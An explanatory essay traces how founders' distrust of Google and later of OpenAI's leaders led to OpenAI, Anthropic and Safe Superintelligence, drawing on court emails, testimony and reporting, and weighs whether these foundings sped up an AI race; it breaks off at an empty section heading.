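# How distrust of rival labs led to OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and whether founding them sped up the AI race

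## Background: the labs, the order in which they appeared, and what is meant by a race

OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) are companies that develop artificial intelligence. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in 2021, and SSI in 2024. Their founders feared that very powerful AI could do catastrophic harm and doubted that an existing developer would handle it well, so each time they started another. Critics think this added competitors to a race that the founders themselves considered dangerous. Defenders reply that the race was coming anyway and that it matters who takes part.

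"Very powerful AI" covers both artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a system would do what its makers intend. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* points out that testing can reveal failures but cannot prove that no serious ones remain. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in 2026 that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the means of overseeing it, although companies try to list every possible risk in a share prospectus.

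### What a frontier lab does

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A safety-focused lab is a frontier lab, or one that aims to be, whose founders gave reducing catastrophic risk from AI as a main reason for starting it. The incumbent is the developer already in the field, and the entrant is the new lab founded in response to it. An entrant can later become an incumbent. In 2015 OpenAI was the entrant and Google the incumbent, but OpenAI had become an incumbent by the time Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

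The models these labs make are very large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a model, the lab first cuts text into short fragments called tokens. Software computes the model's guess at the next token, measures how far off the guess was, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. In later stages, engineers reward the answers that people or automatic checks prefer. The lab then tests the model, including for dangerous abilities, and sells access to it.

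All of this takes compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. A common rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations in a training run as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 is made up of roughly two operations per parameter to produce each guess and four more to work out the correction. Take one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, round numbers that describe no particular company's product. The result is about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need some 9,500 years to get through them, while 100,000 such chips working together would need about five weeks. And that is one run. The experiments that come before it need chips as well, and so does every customer afterwards.

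Labs accept the expense because larger training runs have, so far, produced better models in a fairly predictable way. A team at OpenAI measured this pattern in 2020, and four of the team's members went on to found Anthropic. Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* cites Anthropic's disclosures to investors, which put its computing commitments at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic can, however, leave its agreements with SpaceX at 90 days' notice after the first months of 2027.

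Labs are also limited by a shortage of experienced researchers. A lab cannot rerun a training job of this size very often, so it depends on people who can tell in advance which design will still work at a hundred times the scale. Much of that knowledge comes from having done it before, which few organisations have. What investors pay gives some idea of how scarce such people are. Singh, drawing on a count by *The Economist*, reports that researchers leaving established companies had founded 29 new laboratories within two years and raised a combined $23 billion, although fewer than 35 per cent of these labs had released anything commercial. Most of that money therefore backed people rather than products. The investors may have overpaid, but as long as they are willing to fund such labs, a handful of well-known researchers who fall out with their employer can realistically set up a competitor,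 an option most dissatisfied employees lack.

### Five labs, in order

DeepMind comes first on the list because the later foundings trace back to it. Three people founded it in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and in 2023 Google merged it with its other main AI group to form Google DeepMind. The list also includes xAI because its founding is similar enough to those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence to make a useful comparison. Musk co-founded OpenAI, fell out with its leaders, and then started xAI as a competitor.

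| Lab | Founders | Where they had worked | Developer they distrusted | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010; Google bought it in 2014) | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | University College London (Hassabis, Legg); consulting (Suleyman) | None known | Part of Google; makes the Gemini 4 models |
| OpenAI (2015) | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Y Combinator (Altman); Tesla and SpaceX (Musk); Stripe (Brockman); Google (Sutskever) | Google, as owner of DeepMind | Private; plans to list in the first half of 2027; newest models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
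| Anthropic (2021) | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Chris Olah | OpenAI | OpenAI | On the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026; newest model Claude Fable 5.2 |
| xAI (2023) | Elon Musk and eleven researchers and engineers | Tesla and SpaceX (Musk); DeepMind, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and others | OpenAI and Google | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026; makes Grok and rents compute to rivals |
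| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | OpenAI (Sutskever, Levy); Apple, then start-up investing (Gross) | OpenAI, by inference | Private; no public model known; has a large compute deal with Nvidia |

The evidence in the distrust column is stronger for some labs than for others. Musk has set out his complaints against OpenAI in court. Anthropic's founders say they left over OpenAI's direction on safety, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. SSI's launch statement named no rival, so its entry rests on what Sutskever did at OpenAI before he left. SSI's three founders also did not all come from the same place, although SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) describes them all as former OpenAI researchers, which is probably a mistake in the case of Gross.

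Sutskever and Musk each appear twice in the table. Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI, then left OpenAI to found SSI, which he has run since Gross departed for Meta in 2025. Musk co-founded OpenAI and later xAI. Together with Anthropic's seven founders, this small group helped found most of the labs in the table. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, made a similar point about Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected in May 2026 because he had filed too late. In the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, she said the trial was a reminder of how much the future of AI depends on a very small group of powerful figures "and their personal rivalries".

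The companies' legal and financial positions changed quickly during 2026. Anthropic's share sale was the largest in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) called it the first publicly traded frontier AI company. That is true only of companies whose main business is frontier AI, since SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed five months earlier, and Google's parent, Alphabet, has been publicly traded for two decades. In June, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted draft listing documents to the US regulator, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). EconoTimes, a small outlet, reported in *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) that by 1 December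 OpenAI had delayed the listing until 2027 and had lowered its fundraising targets because investors showed less interest than it had expected.

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, SSI had no notable model or research paper that SiliconANGLE could point to in July 2026, after two years of work. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in late August that a first product might be close.

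The leading labs that sell models are close in capability. *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter on the industry, put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one composite measure of capability and three points behind it on another, the Artificial Analysis index. Google claims third place on the Artificial Analysis index for its Gemini 4 Neon, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Such rankings change within weeks.

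"Incumbent" and "entrant" also suggest a clearer division between the labs than their finances support. Google bought shares in Anthropic in a private placement alongside the listing, and Alphabet is among SSI's backers. Musk founded xAI to compete with labs he distrusted, and its successor is now part of a SpaceX segment named "Super Intelligence". According to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, the segment includes Grok, the social network X and computing capacity that SpaceX leases to Anthropic and Google. One unnamed customer supplied 34.5 per cent of all SpaceX revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Business Today relays a Bloomberg report, from a single anonymous source, that the customer is Anthropic. If so, and if the whole sum belongs to that segment, about two thirds of the segment's revenue came from Anthropic, another of OpenAI's rivals.

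### What "race" means here

Competition between AI companies is a race, rather than ordinary commercial competition, to the extent that developers believe the first to reach some level of capability will gain an advantage, or do damage, that latecomers cannot undo. Not everyone in the industry accepts this view. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for a market in which many companies succeed rather than a race with a single winner.

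Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to move faster, or spend less on safety, because others may get there first. For example, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, and afterwards said that the pause had come at "a real competitive cost". OpenAI had an interest in saying this, since it was arguing for common standards that would also bind its rivals. It also paused despite the pressure. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, has since argued that competition makes it harder to put safety first.

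In a race to the bottom, rivals lower their safety standards in response to one another to avoid falling behind. One lab might cut its testing before a release from two months to two weeks, and a second might then do the same for fear of losing customers. SiliconANGLE says that many of SSI's peers have "lowered the bar" on safety in pursuit of commercial success, but offers no evidence. Even if that is right, it would show only that standards fell, not that the labs were responding to one another. Several labs could each relax their rules for their own reasons, and the result would look much the same from outside.

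The race to the top is the claim that one lab's good safety practice pushes rivals to match it. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. By early December, Zvi reported in *AI #197* that OpenAI was allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators". But both companies were under pressure from politicians and the public at the time, so each might have acted without the other.

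The counterfactual is what would have happened if nobody had founded a given lab. Carl Tobias, a law professor at the University of Richmond, made a claim about this when he told the Associated Press that AI was likely to continue "even if it isn't OpenAI". He was commenting in passing on a lawsuit and offered no analysis, but many defences of these companies take the same form.

### The two questions

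The first question is whether distrust explains the foundings. It does if the founders would have stayed where they were, or done something else with their careers, had they trusted the incumbent. Their voicing distrust is not enough to show this, because they could also have been moved by money, ambition, or a technical idea that an employer would not back. The 29 laboratories in *The Economist*'s count are a reason for caution, because they had a variety of aims and it is hard to believe that distrust of a rival lay behind all of them. When researchers can raise a billion dollars on their reputations, some will leave even if they trust their bosses.

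The second question is whether the foundings made the race faster or less safe, which are separate matters. A lab sped up the race if some dangerous level of capability arrives earlier than it would have without the lab. It made the world less safe if catastrophe is more likely than it would have been without the lab. An earlier arrival leaves less time for safety research and legislation, which makes catastrophe more likely. But a lab could bring the date forward and still lower the probability of catastrophe, if its methods made everyone's systems safer by enough to outweigh the lost time. Anthropic's defenders believe something like this. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the lab, so every answer has to be inferred from models of how rivals behave and from the timing of what they did.

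Even if the first answer is yes, and Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI purely because they no longer trusted its leaders, the size of T′ − T would still be unknown. It depends on whether OpenAI and Google hurried because Claude existed, and on where the same researchers and money would otherwise have gone. With the same motive, the seven founders might have stayed and improved OpenAI's models sooner, or moved to universities and slowed the whole field a little. A no would not settle the matter either, because a lab's effect on its rivals can differ from its founders' motives. A lab founded for profit can raise its rivals' standards, and one founded out of conscience can make them rush.

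Motive may still matter in another way to whether founding these labs sped up the race. Founders who left because they distrusted a rival's leaders have a particular reason to fear that rival finishing first and to doubt any offer it makes to slow down.

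## OpenAI: founded so that Google would not be first

OpenAI's founders did not want Google's DeepMind to be the first to build AGI. Yet DeepMind's own founders had worried about safety too. Their plan, as an interviewer at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reminded Demis Hassabis, was to "solve intelligence and then solve everything else". Hassabis thought that a single group should do it. According to *Book review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, he pictured elite scientists working together in a secluded research centre, like the physicists of the Manhattan Project. A group without rivals could stop and check its work without falling behind anyone. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours (Council on Foreign Relations, *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*), so his book probably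 leans towards Hassabis's view of events.

### DeepMind's sale to Google

By late 2012 Peter Thiel, one of DeepMind's first investors, had declined to put in more money because he found the company too expensive and its field too mainstream. Facebook, Google and Elon Musk then showed interest in buying it. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk, who already had a stake in DeepMind, tried to buy it in early 2014. According to *Book review*, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute. Musk may have brought about this sale by boasting of his DeepMind investment to Google's co-founder Larry Page.

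Google confirmed the purchase in January 2014 and was setting up an AI ethics board as part of the deal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* described the board as a reported condition of the sale and put the price at roughly $500 million. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, said in an article on the Oxford Martin School's website that Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee ethics and safety. He added that he did not know the details of the negotiations. Several sources therefore support the existence of the condition, but its wording is not well documented, and it is unclear what power the board would have had if Google had disagreed with it.

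### Musk's quarrel with Page

Musk traces OpenAI to an argument with Page, a story he repeated under oath in April 2026 at the trial of his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. Musk told the jury that OpenAI existed because Page had called him that. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, adds that Page had been predicting an AI utopia and that Musk thought Page was not taking the risks seriously.

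The story suited Musk's case, since it gave OpenAI an unselfish origin that he could accuse its leaders of betraying. But he had told at least part of it before he sued in 2024. Fortune (2023) reported that he described OpenAI on a podcast in November 2023 as a counterweight to Google's power.

The date of the argument is a bigger difficulty. The New York Times, which spoke to two of the guests, placed it at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2015 (reprinted in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2023). Musk's birthday is 28 June, and by then Sam Altman had proposed the new laboratory and Musk had agreed to his plan. Musk and Page may have argued about AI before, and Musk had wanted to keep DeepMind out of Google's hands since at least 2014. But if Page used the word at that party, the insult can only have strengthened a decision Musk had already largely made.

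### Altman's email and the plan

Altman was then running Y Combinator (YC), which invests in very young companies. On the evening of 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and the researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk answered two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

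Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces this exchange from the court record. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects it with many others. These emails are the best evidence about the founding, because the founders wrote them before they had a legal dispute. However, the parties to the lawsuit chose which emails to release, including some that OpenAI published on its blog, and parts of the text are blacked out.

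In the email, Altman argued that nobody can stop AI, so somebody will build it first, that it would be better if that were not Google, and that a new laboratory could get there instead. He defended none of these claims. He presumably gave no reason for preferring someone other than Google because he expected Musk to agree. Even he doubted that a new laboratory could win. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports his testimony that he almost did not start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead. Altman also did not consider that, even if nobody could stop AI, a second well-funded laboratory might make it arrive sooner.

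Altman sent Musk a fuller plan on 24 June. The laboratory would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future that seemed safest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was not obvious how to do that, five men from the technology industry would decide. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Altman also suggested holding back a public letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way.

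By 20 November the proposed board consisted of Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, with two outsiders to join later. Altman wanted the bylaws to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk wanted the laboratory to be independent of YC. He also thought that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would "probably" work better than the structure Altman had proposed. That view seems to conflict with what he told the jury in 2026. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he testified that AI could be stopped from "killing us all" only if people seeking a profit never got hold of it. He later acknowledged that his own company, xAI, is for-profit.

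Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was meanwhile drafting the announcement. He hoped OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group" and turn the conversation towards humanity winning, whichever company came out ahead. Musk replied the same evening that OpenAI should announce $1 billion in commitments, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He said he would cover whatever other donors did not.

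### The launch and DeepMind's counteroffers

On the morning of 11 December, two hours before the announcement, Altman wrote to Musk that he had "just got word" that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join OpenAI. He said DeepMind's people were cornering recruits at NIPS, the field's main academic conference, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later recorded that OpenAI raised each founding salary from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch, and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

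Altman was passing on what someone else had told him, so his message is weak evidence of what DeepMind did. The evidence about Sutskever is better. Brockman's email of February 2016 mentions the figures that Google "threw at Ilya", and Sutskever testified a decade later that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes from a September 2025 deposition in which Musk said that Sutskever had changed his mind several times, and that Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin and Hassabis had done everything they could to keep him. Musk added that Page never spoke to him again. Altman described the effort to Musk as going "to war", but for Google it may have been no more than an attempt to keep a star researcher.

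Musk's tone soon became more urgent. On 19 February 2016, ten weeks after the launch, he told his co-founders that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two to three years. He asked them for "a high sense of urgency" and for a significant result within six to nine months, so that leading researchers would take notice. Sutskever was calmer. He answered that the whole field still lacked key ideas and listed several unsolved problems, among them learning from unlabelled data and coping with language. Three days later, when Brockman asked how far to go on salaries, Musk told him to pay whatever it took:

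> "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress."

Musk added that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He pressed his colleagues to move faster because he feared DeepMind would otherwise be first, which is race dynamics as defined earlier. Commercial pressure cannot explain the hurry, because OpenAI had no shareholders and nothing to sell at the time.

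### Control, Hassabis, Page and secrecy

Of the founders' objections to Google, the evidence is strongest for their fear of concentrated control. Altman based his June plan on this fear, and he wrote in his draft of the launch announcement that AI should not "be concentrated in the hands of the few". In April 2016 Musk wrote that AI's power should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person", and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." At the trial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he recalled that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI in 2015. Altman testified that he and his co-founders did not think one person should be in charge of AGI. The two men disagreed in court about nearly everything else, which makes their agreement on this more credible. The jury did not have to choose between their accounts, because it found that Musk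 had sued too late.

Sutskever and Brockman feared concentrated control by Musk as well as by Google. In September 2017, when Musk wanted to run a planned for-profit version of OpenAI, they wrote to him, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we", and warned him against a structure in which he could become a dictator himself. They questioned Altman's motives in the same email. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that, according to a Musk associate, Altman admitted he had lost much of the pair's trust.

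The distrust of Hassabis as a person came mainly from Musk. Brockman testified that Musk was "very consistent and fixated" on Hassabis, and that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at an early dinner was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, reposted from The Verge, includes this testimony and an email in which Musk called a dinner with Hassabis "extremely alarming", but does not record what Hassabis said there. Some of Musk's grounds were flimsy. According to Mallaby, he denounced Hassabis as an evil genius and cited as evidence a computer game called *Evil Genius* that Hassabis had once worked on. Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI and was close to Musk, still considered Hassabis the central problem in February 2018, when she urged Musk to find a way to slow him down. Musk doubted that he could. Axios' *Google's AI leadership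 shuffle* (2026) reports that Hassabis no longer runs DeepMind, so this reason for distrust, which helped to create OpenAI, has largely gone.

The complaint that Page was indifferent to human extinction is the most alarming of the four, but it rests largely on Musk's account. None of the founders mentions it in the founding-period emails that the litigants released. Page may also have been teasing a friend at a party, or defending a philosophical view that would never have affected how Google ran its labs.

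Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, recalled in a deposition quoted by PC Gamer that Google's several AI groups were publishing their work, so the founders had little reason to complain that Google hid its science. Google was less open about the ethics board. The article on the Oxford Martin School's site pointed out that similar boards at other AI companies "do have a public presence". Outsiders could not tell whether the board, the main safeguard attached to the sale, was working, so the founders had reason to worry even if Hassabis meant everything he promised.

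To DeepMind, the founding of OpenAI looked like a betrayal. Hassabis had invited Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, held at SpaceX. In Mallaby's account, they heard DeepMind's plans there and then used what they had learned "to double-cross him". But Musk, as an early investor in DeepMind, probably knew a good deal already, and Altman's proposal did not depend on anything confidential. Hassabis's more serious grievance is that a second laboratory ended any chance of one team working without a rival.

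Musk's phrase "one mind to rule the world" is probably an unfriendly description of that same single team. A single team in no hurry is safer if the main danger is an AI that nobody can control, because rivals give each other reasons to rush. If the main danger is someone using an AI they control to dominate everyone else, it is safer to have several laboratories of similar strength. Musk feared both. A second laboratory reduced the risk of domination but increased the risk of losing control, and it is not obvious which effect matters more. Hassabis had also weakened his case for a single team by selling to Google, since that careful team would now have belonged to one very large company.

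### A nonprofit that would share its research

OpenAI was meant to differ from Google in two ways. It would be a nonprofit, with no owners expecting a return and so no commercial reason to rush a system out or keep it for itself. It would also give away its research, to stop any one company from monopolizing advanced AI. Brockman explained the reasoning in March 2016, in answers he prepared for a *Wired* fact-checker. If many AI agents had roughly equal capabilities, he wrote, they "could keep any one bad actor in check".

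On 2 January 2016, within weeks of OpenAI's launch, Musk forwarded his co-founders a message objecting to open-sourcing AI, meaning publishing it for anyone to use and modify. The sender's name is blacked out in the released version, but Digitpatrox identifies him as Hassabis. The sender wrote that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and was "actually very dangerous". He pointed to a post from two weeks earlier on the blog Slate Star Codex, which asked whether AI should be open.

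Sutskever summarised the post's argument for the others. The argument assumes that AI undergoes a "hard takeoff", improving from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time, and that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. If OpenAI has published everything, an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware could skip the work of making the AI safe, build the unsafe version and end up with a system far more powerful than any other. Brockman's many equal agents would then offer no protection, because they would not stay equal for long. The argument is much weaker if AI improves gradually, since other developers would have time to respond.

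Sutskever did not dispute the conclusion. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the founders got closer to building AI. The "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still right in the short and perhaps medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

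This exchange weakens the story that OpenAI began with an unconditional promise of openness and later broke it. Musk said at the trial that he had wanted the opposite of Google, which he described as "an open-source nonprofit". But he had agreed to limits on openness three weeks after OpenAI's launch, and Altman's draft bylaws had included one before the launch. The founders did not entirely hide this, since Brockman said in his answers for *Wired* that immediate sharing might not be best for a dangerous technology. Still, readers of the early interviews could easily have thought the promise was unconditional, and that impression gave researchers who valued openness a reason to join. Brockman told Musk in 2016 that Google's policy staff feared OpenAI would persuade the public that any closed-source AI was wrong.

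Publishing was a poor way to keep Google from being first. Google had far more computers than OpenAI, so it could do more with any good idea OpenAI published. Sutskever thought in February 2016 that the field lacked ideas more than computers, and if so, OpenAI's papers would have given a richer rival the ideas it was short of.

Musk also soon lost confidence in the nonprofit form. Within about a year of the launch, he wrote to associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because its "sense of urgency is not as high". People who feared that haste would cause a catastrophe should have counted a lower sense of urgency in the nonprofit's favour. The search for capital later divided the founders, and Musk left the board in 2018. In its Charter that year, OpenAI promised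 to stop competing with a safer project that was close to success, a commitment absent from its 2015 plans.

### Talent, status and science

Money was a minor motive for at least some of the first recruits. According to Brockman's email of February 2016, Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech, about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI's founding salary was $275,000, plus a small share in YC's companies. That share might have grown valuable, however, and another candidate, who was earning $800,000 at Facebook, worried about the pay cut. Some may have joined for the mission. Altman reported on launch day that recruits were saying DeepMind's offers lacked "do the right thing" on their side, although he was reassuring his main donor when he wrote it.

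OpenAI's founders also wanted to build AGI themselves, in the way they thought best. Altman planned to create the first general AI, which was an ambition as much as a precaution. Mallaby writes that Sutskever loved OpenAI's reverence for engineers, whereas Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force without intelligence. A researcher with Sutskever's tastes might have preferred OpenAI to Google even if he fully trusted Page.

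Status mattered most clearly to Musk. Mallaby thinks Musk was bitter about losing DeepMind and wanted nobody to build AI if he could not. OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, similarly attributed Musk's lawsuit to "sour grapes" when he addressed the jury. Mallaby's account draws heavily on Hassabis, and Savitt was defending OpenAI, so neither is neutral. But Musk had tried to buy DeepMind, then the leading AI lab, before he helped found OpenAI, which suggests he cared who held the power at least as much as how concentrated it was.

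If the founders had trusted Google, Altman's May 2015 case for the laboratory would have lost its main premise, and he might well have stayed with start-ups. Musk might have funded a laboratory anyway, because he already wanted one of his own. Sutskever knew Google's AI research from working there and still hesitated until the morning of the launch, so distrust of Google was probably not his deciding reason for joining.

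## Anthropic: founded by people who no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders

Anthropic's founders had worked under the people they came to distrust, unlike most of OpenAI's founders, who had judged Google from outside. Several had built the models that made OpenAI famous. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, joined OpenAI in mid-2016 and left at the end of 2020 as vice president of research. The most detailed account of those years is a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by the Greek news outlet To Vima. Hagey and Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, but rarely say who told them what.

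### Who would run OpenAI, 2016 to 2018

In early 2016, Amodei was a researcher at Google. He shared a house in San Francisco with his sister, Daniela, and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy associated with effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and calculation, and its members were among the first to worry about AI. Greg Brockman knew Daniela from Stripe and often visited.

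Brockman, Amodei and Karnofsky argued one day about whom AI developers should warn. Brockman thought developers had a duty to tell the whole American public what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to broadcast the most dramatic expectations, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. Brockman later came to see this disagreement as the core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. It cannot have mattered much to Amodei at the time, since he joined OpenAI a few months later.

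The first serious trouble came in 2017. Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing every employee and what each had contributed. Between six and twelve of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, and Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel. That autumn, a policy adviser Amodei had hired proposed that OpenAI coordinate between AI companies, and eventually between them and the US government. This gave Brockman the idea of raising money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China, so as not to upset the world order. Amodei considered this close to treason and thought about resigning. Of the quarrels Hagey and Jin describe, this one is the most clearly connected to catastrophic risk.

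After Musk left in early 2018, Sam Altman took charge. He and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei said he would stay if those two were not in charge, and Altman promised they would not be. Amodei then heard from Brockman that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. Altman could have kept both promises, but the ability to fire him would have given Brockman and Sutskever a good deal of power over him, which Amodei had been bargaining to prevent.

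### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the Microsoft deal

The next dispute was over who would work on OpenAI's language models. OpenAI researcher Alec Radford had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, the models that later powered ChatGPT. Daniela Amodei, whom Brockman had recruited to OpenAI, led the language project with Radford, while Dario was research director. Brockman wanted to join the project, but the Amodeis refused. When Altman pressed them, Daniela offered to step down from leading it rather than accept Brockman. Dario then listed the objections to Brockman at a staff meeting. He included Radford's reluctance to work with Brockman, which mortified Radford. Altman and Brockman gave way.

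GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion. The reason to expect a return from so large a jump lay in the scaling laws that Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown, Amodei and others at OpenAI published in January 2020. For models with enough data and training time, they found that

L ≈ (N꜀ / N)^0.076

where L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is again the number of parameters and N꜀ is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, N grew about 117-fold. Since 117^0.076 is roughly 1.44, the formula gives an error about 30 per cent lower. The exponent is small, so each further gain costs many times more than the last. But a lab could now estimate the gain before paying for it, which made it much easier to ask an investor for a very large sum.

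OpenAI had found such an investor in July 2019, when Microsoft put in $1 billion. In its announcement, quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI said it needed a lot of capital for computing power. It said the obvious way to cover the cost was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". Instead, it would license some of its technology, with Microsoft as the preferred partner. Within about a year it was selling access to GPT-3, which OpenAI (2020) called its first commercial product. Anyone at OpenAI who feared that commerce would change the laboratory could have cited those two announcements.

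Relations between the executives were getting worse. Amodei felt that Altman played down his contribution. He resented Brockman discussing OpenAI's Charter on a podcast, because Amodei had done more of the work on it. In 2018, when Brockman asked him to check a slide, he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were about to meet Barack Obama without him. In 2019 he asked to be made vice president, and that November Altman wrote to the board that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Altman wrote, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

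The truce lasted a few months. According to Hagey and Jin, Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him. They denied it. When he said he had heard it from another senior executive, Daniela fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what he meant. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began to shout at him. In March 2020 he asked the executives to review one another in writing. In his review of Daniela, Brockman accused her of inventing bureaucratic procedures to get her way. He had shown the text to Altman first, and Altman thought it "tough but fair". Daniela answered it point by point.

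### The departures

In late 2020 a group formed around Amodei to start a company. Altman visited Amodei at home and asked him to stay. Amodei replied that he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

Sources differ slightly on how many people left. OpenAI spoke of Amodei and "a handful" of colleagues. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for *Time*, Billy Perrigo counts Amodei and six other senior staff, with seven more following soon after the founding. Hagey and Jin count the two Amodeis and nearly a dozen others, which agrees with Perrigo's count if they included the seven who followed.

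The seven people Anthropic calls its founders were an unusually complete team, able to start training large models as soon as they had chips. Kaplan and McCandlish had done much of the work on scaling laws, and Brown was the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. Chris Olah studied what happens inside neural networks. Dario Amodei had directed the research, Jack Clark had run policy, and Daniela Amodei had managed people and negotiated the exit with the lawyers.

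### What each side has said about the split

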